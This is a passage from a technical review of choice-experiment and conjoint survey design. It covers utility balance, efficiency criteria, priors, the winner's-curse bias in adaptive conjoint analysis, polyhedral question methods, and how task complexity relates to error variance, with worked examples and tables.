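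Scarpa and Rose's most balanced design needs more choices than the design with the lowest D-error, and has a D-error of 0.419 compared with 0.189. This agrees with the algebra, in which exact ties are not optimal. "Utility-balanced" is therefore a loose name for what these searches produce, since the design with the lowest D-error scores only 10% on balance. That design avoids the lopsided questions of a carelessly built survey but keeps utility differences wherever they are informative. They conclude that researchers should not use balance itself as the target.

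The design in which one policy is always better and more expensive performs poorly, even though it forces a trade-off in every question, because the restriction also limits which choice probabilities the designer can achieve. These rankings hold only for the assumed part-worths, and Scarpa and Rose collected no survey responses. They also note that any design that identifies the effects, even a random one, will work in a sufficiently large sample. Searching for an efficient design therefore matters when respondents are scarce or expensive.

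### When the researcher wants a price

A precise set of part-worths does not guarantee a precise willingness to pay, which is the ratio of two of them. Scarpa and Rose therefore propose C-efficiency, a criterion that Kanninen had introduced in 1993 for simpler surveys. If α is the part-worth of the feature and β that of money, the variance of the ratio is approximately

Var(α/β) ≈ [Var(α) − 2(α/β)Cov(α, β) + (α/β)²Var(β)] / β²

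The middle term makes the difference. Suppose a survey estimates the handle's part-worth at 2 with a standard error of 0.3, and that of the $25 price cut at 5 with a standard error of 0.6. The handle is then worth $10. If the two errors are unrelated, the standard error of the $10 estimate is $1.92. If they have a correlation of 0.8, so that a survey that overestimates one part-worth tends to overestimate the other, it falls to $0.90 because the errors partly cancel in the ratio. The survey of exact ties in the previous section is the limiting case.

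The C-error in Scarpa and Rose's comparison is the sum of these variances over the attributes. Minimising it gave 0.455, against 0.519 for the design with the lowest D-error, so the same precision in willingness to pay takes about 12% fewer respondents. However, the t statistics of the part-worths fell from about 2.0 to 1.1, so a researcher who also wanted significant part-worths would need about three times as many respondents. This version of the criterion ignored the status-quo constant, which would take 740 choices to become significant.

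Scarpa and Rose still recommend the C-error when a study's purpose is to estimate willingness to pay. In this example, the D-efficient design is only slightly worse for willingness to pay and much better for everything else. Researchers with several purposes can combine the criteria or include the constant, and those who care more about some attributes can weight the variances.

Knowing exactly what people would pay for each attribute is not enough to specify a prior. The designer also needs to know how consistently people answer to tell which questions are close. Scarpa and Rose show one choice set at three scales, where a higher scale means more consistent answers, with the same willingness to pay throughout. At a scale of 1, the first policy gets 95% of the choices, the second 5% and the status quo almost none. At a scale of 0.2, the shares are 57%, 31% and 12%.

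### Choosing the prior

Everything the search gains depends on the assumed part-worths, and researchers disagree about what to assume.

Street and Burgess are the best-known developers of designs that assume zero part-worths. This assumption makes the problem much easier, because the alternatives in each question are then equally likely to be chosen and the designer can use the mathematics of linear models. One simple method, the shifted design, takes an orthogonal list of alternatives and builds each one's rival by moving every attribute up one level, with the highest level going back to the lowest, so the two never share a level of any attribute. The researcher needs no pilot study and cannot distort the search with a bad guess. Scarpa and Rose object that assuming zero part-worths contradicts the reason for doing the survey, since researchers choose attributes because they expect people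 to care about them.

A fixed non-zero prior, as in Huber and Zwerina's work, builds those expectations into the design. Its weakness is that the search assumes they are correct. Huber and Zwerina tested this by using badly wrong part-worths and found that the gains were "diminished, but still substantial".

Sándor and Wedel replaced the single guess with a distribution based on managers' beliefs. The computer draws many sets of part-worths from this distribution, calculates a candidate design's D-error for each, and searches for the design with the lowest average. In the bag survey, if Hauser's part-worths and part-worths of zero are considered equally likely, the original questions have an average D-error of 11.9 (from 22.8 and 1.00), and the improved questions average 4.5. The comparison depends almost entirely on the case with large part-worths, because D-errors grow very quickly when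 choices become predictable. Minimising the average therefore protects the researcher mainly against lopsided questions, and much less against the waste that occurs when part-worths are small.

Ferrini and Scarpa (2005), in *Experimental Designs for Environmental Valuation with Choice-Experiments*, tested all three approaches by simulation. They took their part-worths from a real study of a programme to improve the rural landscape, with attributes such as mountain land and stone walls. Simulated people chose among two policies and the status quo. For each design and sample size, Ferrini and Scarpa generated 550 data sets and compared the estimated willingness to pay with the true one. The table gives the average error for the most valued attribute, extensive work on mountain land, as a percentage of the true value. The last two columns give the error when the analyst estimates a more elaborate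 model than the one that generated the answers.

| Prior | Right model, 100 answers | Right model, 500 answers | Over-elaborate model, 100 answers | Over-elaborate model, 500 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (shifted design) | 19% | 12% | 27% | 18% |
| Fixed | 20% | 9% | 32% | 17% |
| Wide uniform distribution | 22% | 10% | 28% | 12% |
| Distribution from a pilot study | 18% | 8% | 22% | 11% |

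The distribution from a pilot does best in every column. The fixed prior is no better than zero in small samples, and it is worse when the model is wrong. Zero priors do clearly worse only in the larger samples, where, oddly, the shifted design overestimates willingness to pay by about 10% whether there are 100 answers or 500. If the analyst uses the right model, this kind of error should shrink with more data, whichever questions were asked, so the design is probably not the only cause.

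The fixed-prior design has a D-error only 2% lower than the shifted design, because most of the part-worths are between 0.4 and 0.7 and zero is a reasonable approximation. Huber and Zwerina's 10–50% saving is the range for the cases they tried, and studies of mild preferences may save less. The design based on the pilot distribution has a D-error about a third higher than the fixed-prior design but gives the most accurate estimates of willingness to pay, which is another reason to choose the criterion to suit the purpose.

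Ferrini and Scarpa then generated answers from a model that none of the designs was built for. In this model, people disliked the status quo for reasons that its attributes did not capture, and those who liked one policy more than expected tended to like the other more as well. The ranking of the designs reversed. The shifted design was the most robust, and estimates were more biased when the designer had built in more information. This result need not conflict with Huber and Zwerina's, because they varied the part-worths but kept the model, while Ferrini and Scarpa changed the model. Economists often find that preferences for the proposed policies are correlated in this way, so the warning matters in practice. Ferrini and Scarpa conclude that environmental economists may not have missed much by being slow to adopt efficient designs.

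Current software mostly leaves the decision to the user. The SAS macro requires assumed part-worths and treats them as true. Q Research Software's *The Efficient Algorithm For Choice Model Experimental Designs* describes an algorithm that accepts a mean and a standard deviation for every level. In its example about cars, raising the price from $20,000 to $30,000 has a mean part-worth of −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a price of $80,000 has −3 with a standard deviation of 1.5. These values suit a designer who is fairly sure that people dislike high prices but less sure how much. For a preference that could go either way, such as a Honda over a Ford, the example uses a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The designer can therefore use what they know about prices without assuming which brand people prefer.

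Researchers can also use part of the sample to improve the prior. Scarpa and Rose consider a study with a budget for 300 respondents, where an orthogonal design needs 280 and an efficient design should need 200. They would first survey 200 people with the efficient design and compare the estimates with the prior. If the two agree, the researcher can stop and save the cost of the other 100 interviews. If not, the researcher can use the answers to improve the prior and create a new design for the last 100 people. Researchers can also update the prior and the design after each answer within a single interview.

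## Balancing utilities for each respondent as answers arrive

Adaptive conjoint analysis (ACA) chooses each question based on the respondent's earlier answers. Programmers wrote its question-selection routine for the Apple II in the late 1970s. Hauser and Toubia report that ACA still accounted for 37% of Sawtooth Software's sales in 2001.

An ACA interview starts with direct questions about how much each feature matters, which give the software a first estimate of the respondent's part-worths. It then shows pairs of products that differ in a few features, and the respondent rates how strongly they prefer one to the other. After each rating, the software re-estimates the part-worths. It then chooses the next pair from those that keep the features balanced and uncorrelated, taking the one whose products are closest in estimated utility.

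A respondent who chooses a bag with a handle over one with a pocket shows only which bag they prefer, while a rating also shows by how much. ACA treats each rating as a utility difference plus some error and estimates the part-worths by least squares.

### The winner's curse

Hauser and Toubia illustrate the problem with a product that has only two features. Suppose a buyer values a handle at 30 points on the rating scale and a mesh pocket at 20. The pair closest in value is a bag with only a handle and a bag with only a pocket, so the software presents that pair first. For simplicity, suppose the error in the answer is either +20 or −20 points, with equal chances.

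| Error in first answer | First answer, handle minus pocket | Second question | Estimate for handle | Estimate for pocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | +30 | pocket against plain bag | 50 | 20 |
| −20 | −10 | handle against plain bag | 30 | 40 |
| Average | +10 | | 40 | 30 |

The first answer averages 10, which is the true difference, and the error in the second answer also averages out. Yet both estimates end up 10 points too high.

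The bias arises because the first answer affects which question the software asks second. When error in that answer overstates the handle's value relative to the pocket's, the pocket seems less valuable, so pocket against plain bag seems to be the closest remaining pair. The software measures the pocket correctly, then adds the exaggerated difference to estimate the handle's value, which it never checks. When the error favors the pocket, the software doesn't check the pocket's value. If it always asked about the pocket second, the estimates would average 30 and 20, the correct values.

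The proof in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix* covers any error distribution with a mean of zero. Both part-worths rise by the same number of points, so the smaller one rises by a larger percentage, here 50% against 33%. The size of the bias depends on how large the errors are relative to the gap between the features. With normally distributed errors, the bias would be about 7 points for a standard deviation of 20 and 0.3 points for a standard deviation of 5.

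Hauser and Toubia call this a winner's curse, after auctions in which the firm that most overestimates the value of an oil field tends to win it and pay too much. In ACA, the pair that looks closest out of a large pool usually looks that way partly because of earlier errors. The respondent's answer then tends to show a wider gap than the software predicted, and the software raises the part-worths to account for it.

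### How large the bias is in simulations

Hauser and Toubia simulated 1,000 identical respondents who each rated 20 pairs of bags. The ten features, including price, had true part-worths of 10, 20 and so on up to 100. The estimates for the two smallest, one of which was price, were 18% too high, and the rest were 11–13% too high. Willingness to pay is calculated by dividing a feature's part-worth by price's, so the inflated price estimate made most features look less valuable than they were. The most valuable feature was worth $150 but was estimated at $142, so a manufacturer who could add it for $145 would wrongly have left it out. Across the nine features other than price, estimated willingness to pay was about 5.6% too low.

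They then ran simulations to find the cause, with part-worths drawn at random between 0 and 100. The overall bias was 4.21 when ACA balanced the utilities and 0.11 when it picked questions at random from the same pool. In another run they kept the questions ACA had chosen but replaced the errors in the answers with new ones, and the bias disappeared. This is strong evidence for the winner's curse, because the questions were just as closely matched as before and only their link to the earlier errors was gone.

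Asking more questions did not reduce the bias within the length of a normal interview. The bias grew over about the first 20 questions and then stayed level until at least the fortieth. Hauser and Toubia expect that it would disappear if a respondent rated all 1,470 possible pairs.

### Why balance costs more in ratings than in choices

Balancing also made the estimates less precise. In simulations like the first one, ACA's questions were 26.5% less efficient than a fixed orthogonal design. If every question is an exact tie, the information matrix has no inverse in either format. Moving closer to a tie raises p(1−p), but this adds information only to choices, as the earlier algebra showed.

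The two-feature bag shows how much this matters. Suppose the survey has two questions, and the first compares a bag with only a handle to one with only a pocket. The second compares a plain bag either to one with only a pocket, which is a close choice, or to one with both features, which is a lopsided choice. Ratings have an error variance of 1. Choices follow a logit model with part-worths of 3 for the handle and 2 for the pocket.

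| Second question | D-error, ratings | D-error, choices |
|---|---|---|
| Pocket against plain bag | 1.00 | 7.0 |
| Handle and pocket against plain bag | 0.50 | 13.8 |

Asking a close question instead of a lopsided one doubles the number of respondents the researcher needs if they give ratings, but halves it if they make choices. In the lopsided pair, 99% of people would choose the bag with both features, so the researcher would learn almost nothing from their choices. Ratings of that pair would still be useful because they measure the sum of the two part-worths.

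### The laptop bag again

Hauser and Toubia also had data from real people. In the study of the prototype laptop bag, 88 randomly assigned respondents rated a fixed orthogonal set of pairs and 80 rated pairs that ACA chose for them. Response error was 16% larger with the adaptive questions, although some practitioners had expected hard comparisons to hold people's interest and produce better answers. The adaptive questions also gave part-worths that were on average 42% larger, and they put the value of a handle at $27.91, compared with $15.54 from the fixed questions.

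The winner's curse can explain only part of a gap that large, since it produced 12–18% in the simulations. The two groups also contained different people, and each estimate was noisy. The theory predicts a greater excess for small part-worths. The difference was not significant, but the test had little power with ten features. The larger response error is better evidence, because it was significant at the 1% level and the researchers had randomly assigned people to the groups.

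Hauser and Toubia consider the effects modest. They compare the 12–18% bias and the 26.5% loss of efficiency with a response error of about 21% of total utility, and conclude that only decisions that are very sensitive to the part-worths would change. This comparison somewhat understates the problem with ACA, because response errors average out over many respondents and a bias does not. A better reason to consider the effects modest is that most of the bias cancels out in estimates of willingness to pay, which were off by only 5.6% in the first simulation.

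### Whether the analysis can remove the bias

Analysts often improve the estimates for one person by borrowing information from other respondents. Hauser and Toubia warn that adaptive questions can distort these estimates too. Suppose half the sample cares more about handles and half cares more about pockets. After the first question, ACA asks each person about the feature they value less, so the answers about handles come mainly from people who care less about them. When Hauser and Toubia simulated respondents with varied tastes and pooled all the answers in one regression, the estimated part-worths were 41% too low.

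Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, replied that the problem disappears if the analyst uses the likelihood function, which gives the probability of the data for each possible value of the part-worths. In an adaptive survey it has two parts:

P(data | β) = Πₜ P(answerₜ | questionₜ, β) × P(questionₜ | earlier answers)

The software picks each question from the earlier answers, without access to the true part-worths, so the last factor does not depend on β and drops out of the analysis. A Bayesian analyst can therefore ignore how the software chose the questions.

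This is consistent with the two-feature example. A Bayesian who initially considered all part-worths equally plausible would report 50 for the handle after the unlucky first answer. A Bayesian who knew how part-worths are distributed among buyers would suspect that 50 was too high and lower it. Such adjusted estimates are right on average over the whole population.

The argument also holds only if the estimation includes every answer that influenced the questions. Hauser and Toubia's first simulation used the answers to its opening direct questions to help choose the pairs, but not in the estimation. This may be why their more elaborate Bayesian estimates, from a similar simulation, were also too low. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, used the opening answers for both purposes to avoid the problem.

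### Polyhedral questions

Most researchers have since moved from ratings to choices. According to *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026), they did so because choosing is more like buying than rating is, and because choice data directly fit models such as the logit. An adaptive survey that uses choices needs a new way to pick questions, since a choice does not measure a utility difference.

Toubia and colleagues proposed the polyhedral method, which Toubia, Simester and colleagues, in *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation*, had developed for ratings. For choices among four products, it works as follows:

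1. Collect all the part-worths that are consistent with the answers so far. Each choice rules out some of them, and the remaining set is a many-sided solid, or polyhedron.
2. Find its centre, which serves as the current estimate, and its two longest axes, which are the directions in which the respondent's tastes are least certain. Finding the exact axes would take too long during an interview, so the software uses those of an ellipsoid that approximates the polyhedron.
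3. Take the four points where these axes meet the surface. Each represents a possible respondent with different tastes.
4. Find the product that each of these four imaginary people would like best, within a budget. The "cost" of a feature is its estimated part-worth at the centre, so all four products have roughly the same utility there.
5. Show the four products. The answer cuts the polyhedron down to about a quarter of its size, and the software repeats the process.

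Toubia and colleagues call the result choice balance to distinguish it from utility balance. Suppose the answers so far put the value of a bag's handle between $0 and $20. The best next question offers the handle for $10 extra, because either answer halves the range. At the current estimate of $10, the bags with and without the handle have equal utility, but a buyer who values the handle at $16 will find the question easy. The researchers therefore expect little fatigue. Their argument weakens as the range narrows, since the next question would offer the handle for $15, only $1 from this buyer's true value.

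The range rarely narrows that far in a real survey. Toubia and colleagues used the method to help a business school redesign its programmes for executives. They had 18 part-worths to estimate and asked each of 354 people only 12 questions. Among those who started the choice questions, 95% finished. Because everyone answered polyhedral questions, the study cannot show whether another design would have been easier or more accurate.

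Hauser and Toubia also tested this method for the winner's curse. They simulated 200 respondents who answered 16 questions, either polyhedral or orthogonal, and sorted the part-worths by size. The errors did not differ significantly between the two types of question at any size, and the polyhedral questions were 3% more efficient. They point out that the rating version does not favour pairs that look close by accident, because it selects questions by the direction of greatest uncertainty instead of the smallest predicted difference. The choice version does balance utilities at the current estimate, so this explanation fits it less well. The likelihood argument may matter more, because Hauser and Toubia estimated these part-worths with a Bayesian model that used all the answers. The result comes from one simulated setting, so it is thin support for their broader conclusion that adaptive utility-balanced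 choice questions do not appear to be biased.

### Mistakes and noisy respondents

The polyhedral method cannot recover from a mistaken answer. If the buyer who values a handle at $16 mistakenly turns it down at $10, the software discards every value above $10, including the right one. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia fixed this by giving the ruled-out range a lower weight instead of discarding it. If people pick the better of two bags 80% of the time, the software gives 60% of the weight to the range the answer supports and 40% to the whole original range. The upper half of the range, which the answer ruled out, then keeps a 20% chance of containing the true value. The number of regions to track can double with each answer, reaching 65,536 after 16 questions, so the software drops the least likely ones when time runs short.

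In simulations with eight questions per person, they compared these methods with fixed designs. The table shows the error in the estimated part-worths as a fraction of their average size. The group design is Huber and Zwerina's approach, with a prior from a pretest. The last column shows the polyhedral method with both a prior and the allowance for mistakes.

| Answers | Tastes | Orthogonal | Group design | Polyhedral | Polyhedral, improved |
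|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | varied | 0.562 | 0.514 | 0.497 | 0.448 |
| Accurate | similar | 0.450 | 0.404 | 0.441 | 0.392 |
| Noisy | varied | 0.644 | 0.610 | 0.599 | 0.584 |
| Noisy | similar | 0.604 | 0.597 | 0.630 | 0.595 |

Individual adaptation helps most when people answer accurately and differ in their tastes. In that case, the improved method cuts the orthogonal design's error by 20%. When answers are noisy and tastes are similar, the original method is the worst of the four and the improved one gains only 1.5%. This agrees with Hauser and Toubia's result that accurate answers favour questions whose alternatives are closer in utility. The simulated people answered as consistently when the alternatives were close as when they were far apart, so the table leaves out any loss of response efficiency.

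Toubia, Hauser and Garcia then tested the methods on 2,255 wine consumers in the study of screw caps. Each person answered two sets of questions designed by different methods, and later ranked six cases of wine with a chance of winning one. The researchers report that the new methods "show promise relative to existing methods", a weaker claim than the simulations would suggest.

### Different questions for different people

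Louviere, Street and colleagues (2008), in *Modeling the Choices of Individual Decision-Makers by Combining Efficient Choice Experiment Designs*, raise two objections to individual adaptation. One is that the software chooses questions based on the answers the model is meant to explain, and nobody had proved that this avoids selection bias. The likelihood argument removes much of this concern for analysts who use all the data and the right model.

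Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the set of questions a person sees can change how that person responds. They call this a version effect. A set with many high prices, for example, may make people seem more or less sensitive to price, and the set may also affect how consistent their answers are. When two respondents see the same questions, any difference in their answers must come from the respondents, but when each sees a personal set, the researcher cannot tell whether their tastes differ or the questions made them look different. The likelihood argument does not resolve this, because it assumes that the part-worths and the scale stay the same whatever the software asks.

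One way to reduce this problem is to adapt the questions to a group. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) gives each alternative a single value θ, which is the same for all respondents and constant over time. This is the logit model, with θ equal to the exponential of utility. It has no individual estimates for a version effect to distort. But the formula has no separate scale parameter, so if people answer close questions less consistently, the estimates will be closer together than the true values. A 50/50 split in a group may also mean either that everyone finds the two options hard to separate, or that half the group strongly prefers one and half the other, in which case the question is easy for everyone.

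Other recent work adapts to the individual without looking for the most evenly balanced question. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a system that learns a new user's preferences by asking about one criterion at a time. It considers two rules, among others, for choosing the next criterion. One picks the criterion whose answer is hardest to predict. The other picks the one with the greatest information gain, meaning the one whose answer should reveal most about the hidden pattern that links all the user's preferences. For example, a system might be unable to predict whether a user prefers British or American spelling, yet the answer would reveal little else. It could learn more by asking about medical training, even if it predicts fairly confidently that the user has none, because a surprising answer would change its predictions about vocabulary,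 detail and sources. With at most 15 criteria, the system can calculate the gain for every remaining question before it asks the next one.

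## Measuring task complexity and its effect on error variance

The ordinary logit model already predicts that people will be inconsistent when two options are nearly equal. Someone with a 50% chance of choosing either bag will contradict themselves half the time if they answer the question twice, and at 90/10 they will do so 18% of the time. Frequent reversals on close questions are therefore not evidence that the questions confuse people. Critics of efficient designs also claim that the error variance itself rises when a question is hard, which would make people's answers split more evenly than the part-worths and a constant scale imply.

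A single question cannot show whether task complexity affects error variance, because a 56/44 split could come from a small utility gap and careful answers or from a larger gap and careless answers. The researcher needs several questions that depend on the same part-worths, along with a measure of how difficult each question should be.

### Entropy

Swait and Adamowicz (1999), in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, measured difficulty by entropy, a quantity from information theory:

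H = −Σⱼ Pⱼ ln Pⱼ

Entropy is zero when one option is certain to be chosen. It is highest when all J options are equally likely, where it equals ln J.

| Choice probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 0.33 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.69 |
| 77 / 11.5 / 11.5 | 0.70 |
| three equal | 1.10 |
| six equal | 1.79 |

Swait and Adamowicz wanted a single number because separate terms for the number of alternatives, the number of attributes and the distances between them would add many parameters, some of them closely correlated. However, a single number mixes different things. The third row of the table has a clear favourite and the second is evenly split, yet their entropies are almost the same, because the extra option makes up for the lack of balance. In the laptop bag question, adding "neither" raises the entropy from 0.37 to 0.83, although respondents have nothing more to read. Like the percentage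 measure of balance, entropy ignores why the probabilities are close, so a question with two identical bags has the highest entropy possible for two options, even though it is not demanding.

### Scale as a function of entropy

The theory behind the model comes from de Palma, Myers and Papageorgiou, who described consumers with a limited ability to choose. Swait and Adamowicz add that people have a limited budget of mental effort and spend it where it pays, so they think harder about a main course than about a cola. Someone who makes no effort picks each of J alternatives with probability 1/J. Since researchers cannot observe effort, the model leaves it out and lets the scale depend on entropy alone:

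λ = exp(θ₁H + θ₂H²)

The exponential keeps the scale positive, and the squared term lets the effect of complexity change direction. If both θ's are zero, the model is the ordinary logit, so the researcher can test for an effect of complexity by checking whether the extra terms improve the fit. Swait and Adamowicz expected error variance to be low for easy choices, high for moderately complex ones, and low again for the most complex, where the options are so alike that a mistake matters little.

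They fitted the model to ten data sets. A test statistic above 5.99 means that the ordinary logit fits significantly worse.

| Data set | Source | Choices | Test statistic | Error variance as entropy rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yogurt | purchases | 1,641 | 136.6 | falls |
| Canoeing sites | trips | 1,723 | 4.2 | no significant effect |
| Commuting in São Paulo | trips | 2,826 | 34.7 | rises, then falls |
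| Couriers | actual choices | 1,670 | 82.6 | rises, then falls |
| Apartments | survey | 567 | 14.5 | rises, then falls |
| Moose-hunting sites | survey | 832 | 18.8 | falls |
| Orange juice | survey | 1,120 | 88.8 | rises, then falls |
| Orange juice bundles | survey | 2,909 | 0.5 | no significant effect |
| Campsites, Atlantic | survey | 8,463 | 24.2 | falls |
| Campsites, West | survey | 13,955 | 10.3 | falls |

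Scale varies with entropy in eight of the ten data sets, but at the top of the entropy range the variation is the opposite of what the critics claim. Each survey kept the number of alternatives fixed, so higher entropy within a survey can only mean more evenly matched options. In all eight, the reported coefficients imply a higher scale when all the alternatives are perfectly tied than when one is certain to be chosen. The ratio of the two scales ranges from 1.2 to 11. A scale 11 times higher means an error variance more than 100 times lower, and it is hard to believe that people trying harder could have so large an effect.

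Swait and Adamowicz suggest two explanations. People may put more effort into difficult decisions, or the errors may shrink because the options are similar. The second explanation works if options with similar utilities also have similar attributes, because people's unmeasured feelings about them would then be similar too. Equal utilities alone are not enough, since the logit formula already accounts for a small utility gap.

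They also conclude that ignoring complexity will significantly bias the part-worths. Unequal error variances only make the estimates less precise in a linear regression, but they bias the estimates in a logit model, and the bias is worse when the variance depends on the same attributes as utility. The paper reports the fit and the θ's but not the part-worths, so readers cannot tell how large the bias was. Its direction depends on the shape of the curve. In the earlier example, answering the hard question at half the scale raised the handle's estimated value from $10 to $11.36. Answering it at twice the scale would have lowered the estimate to $6.25.

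### Fatigue, learning and a second definition of entropy

Swait and Adamowicz (1996), in *The Effect of Choice Environment and Task Demands on Consumer Behavior*, had earlier tried a version that also accounts for the work a respondent has already done. It sums the entropies of all previous choice sets and lets the scale depend on this cumulative entropy and its square. They expected respondents to learn at first, then answer steadily, then tire.

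In a survey about caribou, people weighed the size of a wilderness area against forestry jobs and taxes. The estimates imply that they tired quickly. Scale rises by about a third over the first unit of cumulative entropy and then falls steeply. After seven choice sets with an entropy of 0.5 each, it is under a quarter of its starting value, and after seven with an entropy of 1.0, people are answering practically at random. But the model with all four complexity terms did not fit this survey significantly better than the ordinary logit, so the curve is a weak basis for limiting a survey to three or four questions. For orange juice, Swait and Adamowicz report learning, but their coefficients give a scale that falls by about a quarter over the first eight units of cumulative entropy before rising again.

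The 1996 version also computes entropy differently. It gives every attribute a weight of the same size, positive or negative, and derives the choice probabilities from those weights before estimating anything. Among six surveys, the improvement in fit was significant at the 5% level for campgrounds and moose hunting, and fell just short of significance for orange juice and transport at a tourist site. A pooled test did not reject the hypothesis that entropy has the same effect in all six. In the pooled estimate, scale peaks at an entropy of about 1.0, where it is 15% higher than at zero entropy, and then declines.

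Scale is lowest at low or middling entropies in the 1999 paper, but highest at middling entropies in the 1996 paper. Both papers use the moose-hunting survey and report an identical fit for it under the ordinary logit, so their results for it can be compared directly. The table gives the scale implied by each paper's coefficients for that survey, relative to a choice with zero entropy.

| Entropy | Scale, entropy from equal weights (1996) | Scale, entropy from estimated part-worths (1999) |
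|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.35 | 1.65 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 1.78 | 0.98 |
| 1.10 | 1.16 | 3.49 |

The two definitions rank the choice sets differently, so a row of the table does not cover the same questions under both. Even so, the same answers produced a hump under one definition and a dip under the other. The 1996 estimates for this survey are imprecise, and that model also includes the cumulative terms, but a researcher asking whether questions with closely matched alternatives make hunters less consistent would draw opposite conclusions from the two papers.

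### Circularity and differences in taste

The 1999 definition is circular because the model calculates entropy from the part-worths it is meant to correct. In a choice between two options, entropy depends only on the utility gap v, so the scale λ and the product λv, which determines the choice probability, also depend only on v. The model is therefore a logit with a differently shaped response curve. Anything else that changes the curve's shape, such as errors that do not follow the extreme-value distribution, will look like an effect of complexity.

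Equal weights avoid this problem but can misjudge which questions are close. Suppose respondents choose between a $100 bag with a handle and a pocket and a plain bag for $75. If each difference counts as one unit, the better-equipped bag has a one-unit advantage and a predicted share of 73%. With Hauser's part-worths, its predicted share is 12%.

Differences in taste can also produce the 1999 pattern without any change in how carefully people answer. Suppose everyone answers at a scale of 1, but a $25 price cut is worth 2 units to half the buyers and 8 to the other half, so the average is 5. Two identical bags with different prices would give these results:

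| Price difference | Share choosing the cheaper bag | Entropy | Scale if everyone had the average taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 71.5% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| $25 | 94.0% | 0.23 | 0.55 |

Half the buyers care little about price, so a few more people choose the expensive bag in the easy question than average tastes would predict. An analyst who assumed identical tastes would instead conclude that the error variance is 2.8 times as large in the easy question. Swait and Adamowicz assumed identical tastes, and they acknowledge that this might explain some of the effect they attribute to scale. They add that models with varied tastes may make the opposite mistake and attribute differences in complexity to differences in taste.

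Experience is also a confounder when people determine their own choice sets. In Swait and Adamowicz's records of the hunters' actual trips, scale rose with entropy. Some hunters knew of as many as 13 sites, which gave them high entropies, and they were probably also the more experienced ones. Burton and Rigby (2012), in *The Self Selection of Complexity in Choice Experiments*, found similar sorting when they let respondents choose between sets of three, four or six alternatives. About 30% chose the largest sets, and the people whose earlier answers had the lowest error variance were the most likely to do so. Such self-selection can make complex questions appear to improve consistency.

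### Measures based on the attributes

Another approach is to measure difficulty from the descriptions themselves. DeShazo and Fermo (2002), in *Designing choice sets for stated preference methods*, studied choice consistency in connection with nature reserves and tourism in Guatemala and Costa Rica. Their five measures of choice set structure separate the amount of information from its arrangement across attributes. *Designs for Stated Preference Experiments* lists two measures of arrangement, the average standard deviation of the attribute levels within each alternative and how much that standard deviation varies.

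Suppose each attribute of a bag is coded 1 at its better level and 0 at its worse. A $75 bag with a handle and a pocket scores 1, 1, 1, which has a standard deviation of zero. A $100 bag with both scores 1, 1, 0, which has a standard deviation of 0.47. The second is harder to judge because the respondent has to weigh the handle and pocket against the higher price. The designer can calculate the standard deviation without knowing any part-worth, which avoids the circularity, but has to put handles and dollars on a common scale. Swait and Adamowicz rejected measures of distance between attributes for that reason.

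Conlon, Dellaert and van Soest (2001), in *Complexity and Accuracy in Consumer Choice*, estimated a separate scale for each of 56 choice sets instead of choosing a formula for the scale in advance. They asked 909 Dutch yogurt consumers to choose among yogurts or buy none. Everyone answered the same eight questions, followed by eight from one of six randomly assigned versions. A constant scale fitted far worse, with a test statistic of 389 on 55 degrees of freedom, where about 73 would have been significant. Because the model also allowed tastes to differ between people, this is better evidence than the entropy estimates that scale changes from question to question.

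To explain the differences, they calculated how accurate the choices were. Their measure compares the utility people get from their choices with what they would get by choosing at random (0) or perfectly (1). They then related accuracy to four features of a choice set:

- The minimum number of mental steps needed to find the best option, which grows with the numbers of attributes and alternatives, had no significant effect.
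- Accuracy was lower when the attributes of a yogurt varied more in how much they added to its utility.
- It was higher when competing yogurts were strong on the same attributes.
- It was higher when the utility gap between them was larger.

The last result does not support the complexity claim, because the logit model predicts it even if the scale is constant. Suppose two bags have utilities of 5 and 3. At a scale of 1, people choose the better one 88% of the time and the accuracy measure is 0.76. If the utility gap shrinks to 0.5, the measure falls to 0.24, although people are no noisier.

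Conlon and colleagues report all the separate scales, which are more informative. Three versions of the questions, with 24 choice sets in all, offered two yogurts described by seven attributes. The scale averages 1.13 in the 12 sets with the smallest utility gaps for the average consumer and 0.87 in the other 12. Evenly matched yogurts again produced more consistent answers than the logit model would predict.

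Another comparison does suggest that wider attribute levels increase error variance. One version of the experiment used wider levels, such as prices of 1.30 and 2.10 guilders instead of 1.50 and 1.90, and 7.5% fat instead of 3.5%. Its average scale was 0.85, compared with 1.08 in the control version, which means 60% more error variance. Respondents were randomly assigned to versions, so differences in taste are an unlikely cause. However, the model assumes that every extra percentage point of fat is equally bad. If people mind the step from 3.5% to 7.5% less than that, their milder reaction would appear as error.

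Complexity may affect more than error variance. In *Complexity effects in choice experiments-based models* (2012), Dellaert, Donkers and van Soest report that both complexity and the time people take to decide affect their decision strategies and utilities. They propose a logit model that adjusts for these influences. If they are right, correcting only the scale would not be enough.

### Asking people how hard the choice was

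All these measures are proxies for difficulty. Duquette, Cameron and DeShazo (2009), in *Subjective Choice Difficulty as a Context Effect in Stated Preference Surveys*, instead had respondents rate the difficulty of each choice and modelled the ratings with a system of simultaneous equations. According to the summary in *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks*, which uses data from a survey about private health risks, common objective measures do not fully explain the ratings, and difficulty also depends on how the complexity of the attributes, the closeness of the utilities and the respondent's mental resources combine. The project was suspended, and the summary does not quantify how much the objective measures leave unexplained.

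Difficulty ratings are ambiguous, because a person may find a question difficult either because the options are hard to understand or because they understand both perfectly and like them equally. In *Measuring Choice Difficulty*, Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026) analyse how the usual measures relate to each other. They show that confidence coincides with understanding in perceptual tasks that pay only for correct answers, but urge caution in applying the measures to economic choices. The payment someone would need to switch to the other option matches their understanding if it is measured in units of utility, but this would be hard to collect in a survey with hypothetical answers.

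### Dissimilar options

Recent work in economics attributes difficulty to trade-offs. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, a paper they have revised since, propose that a choice is easy when the utility gap is large relative to the total difference between the options:

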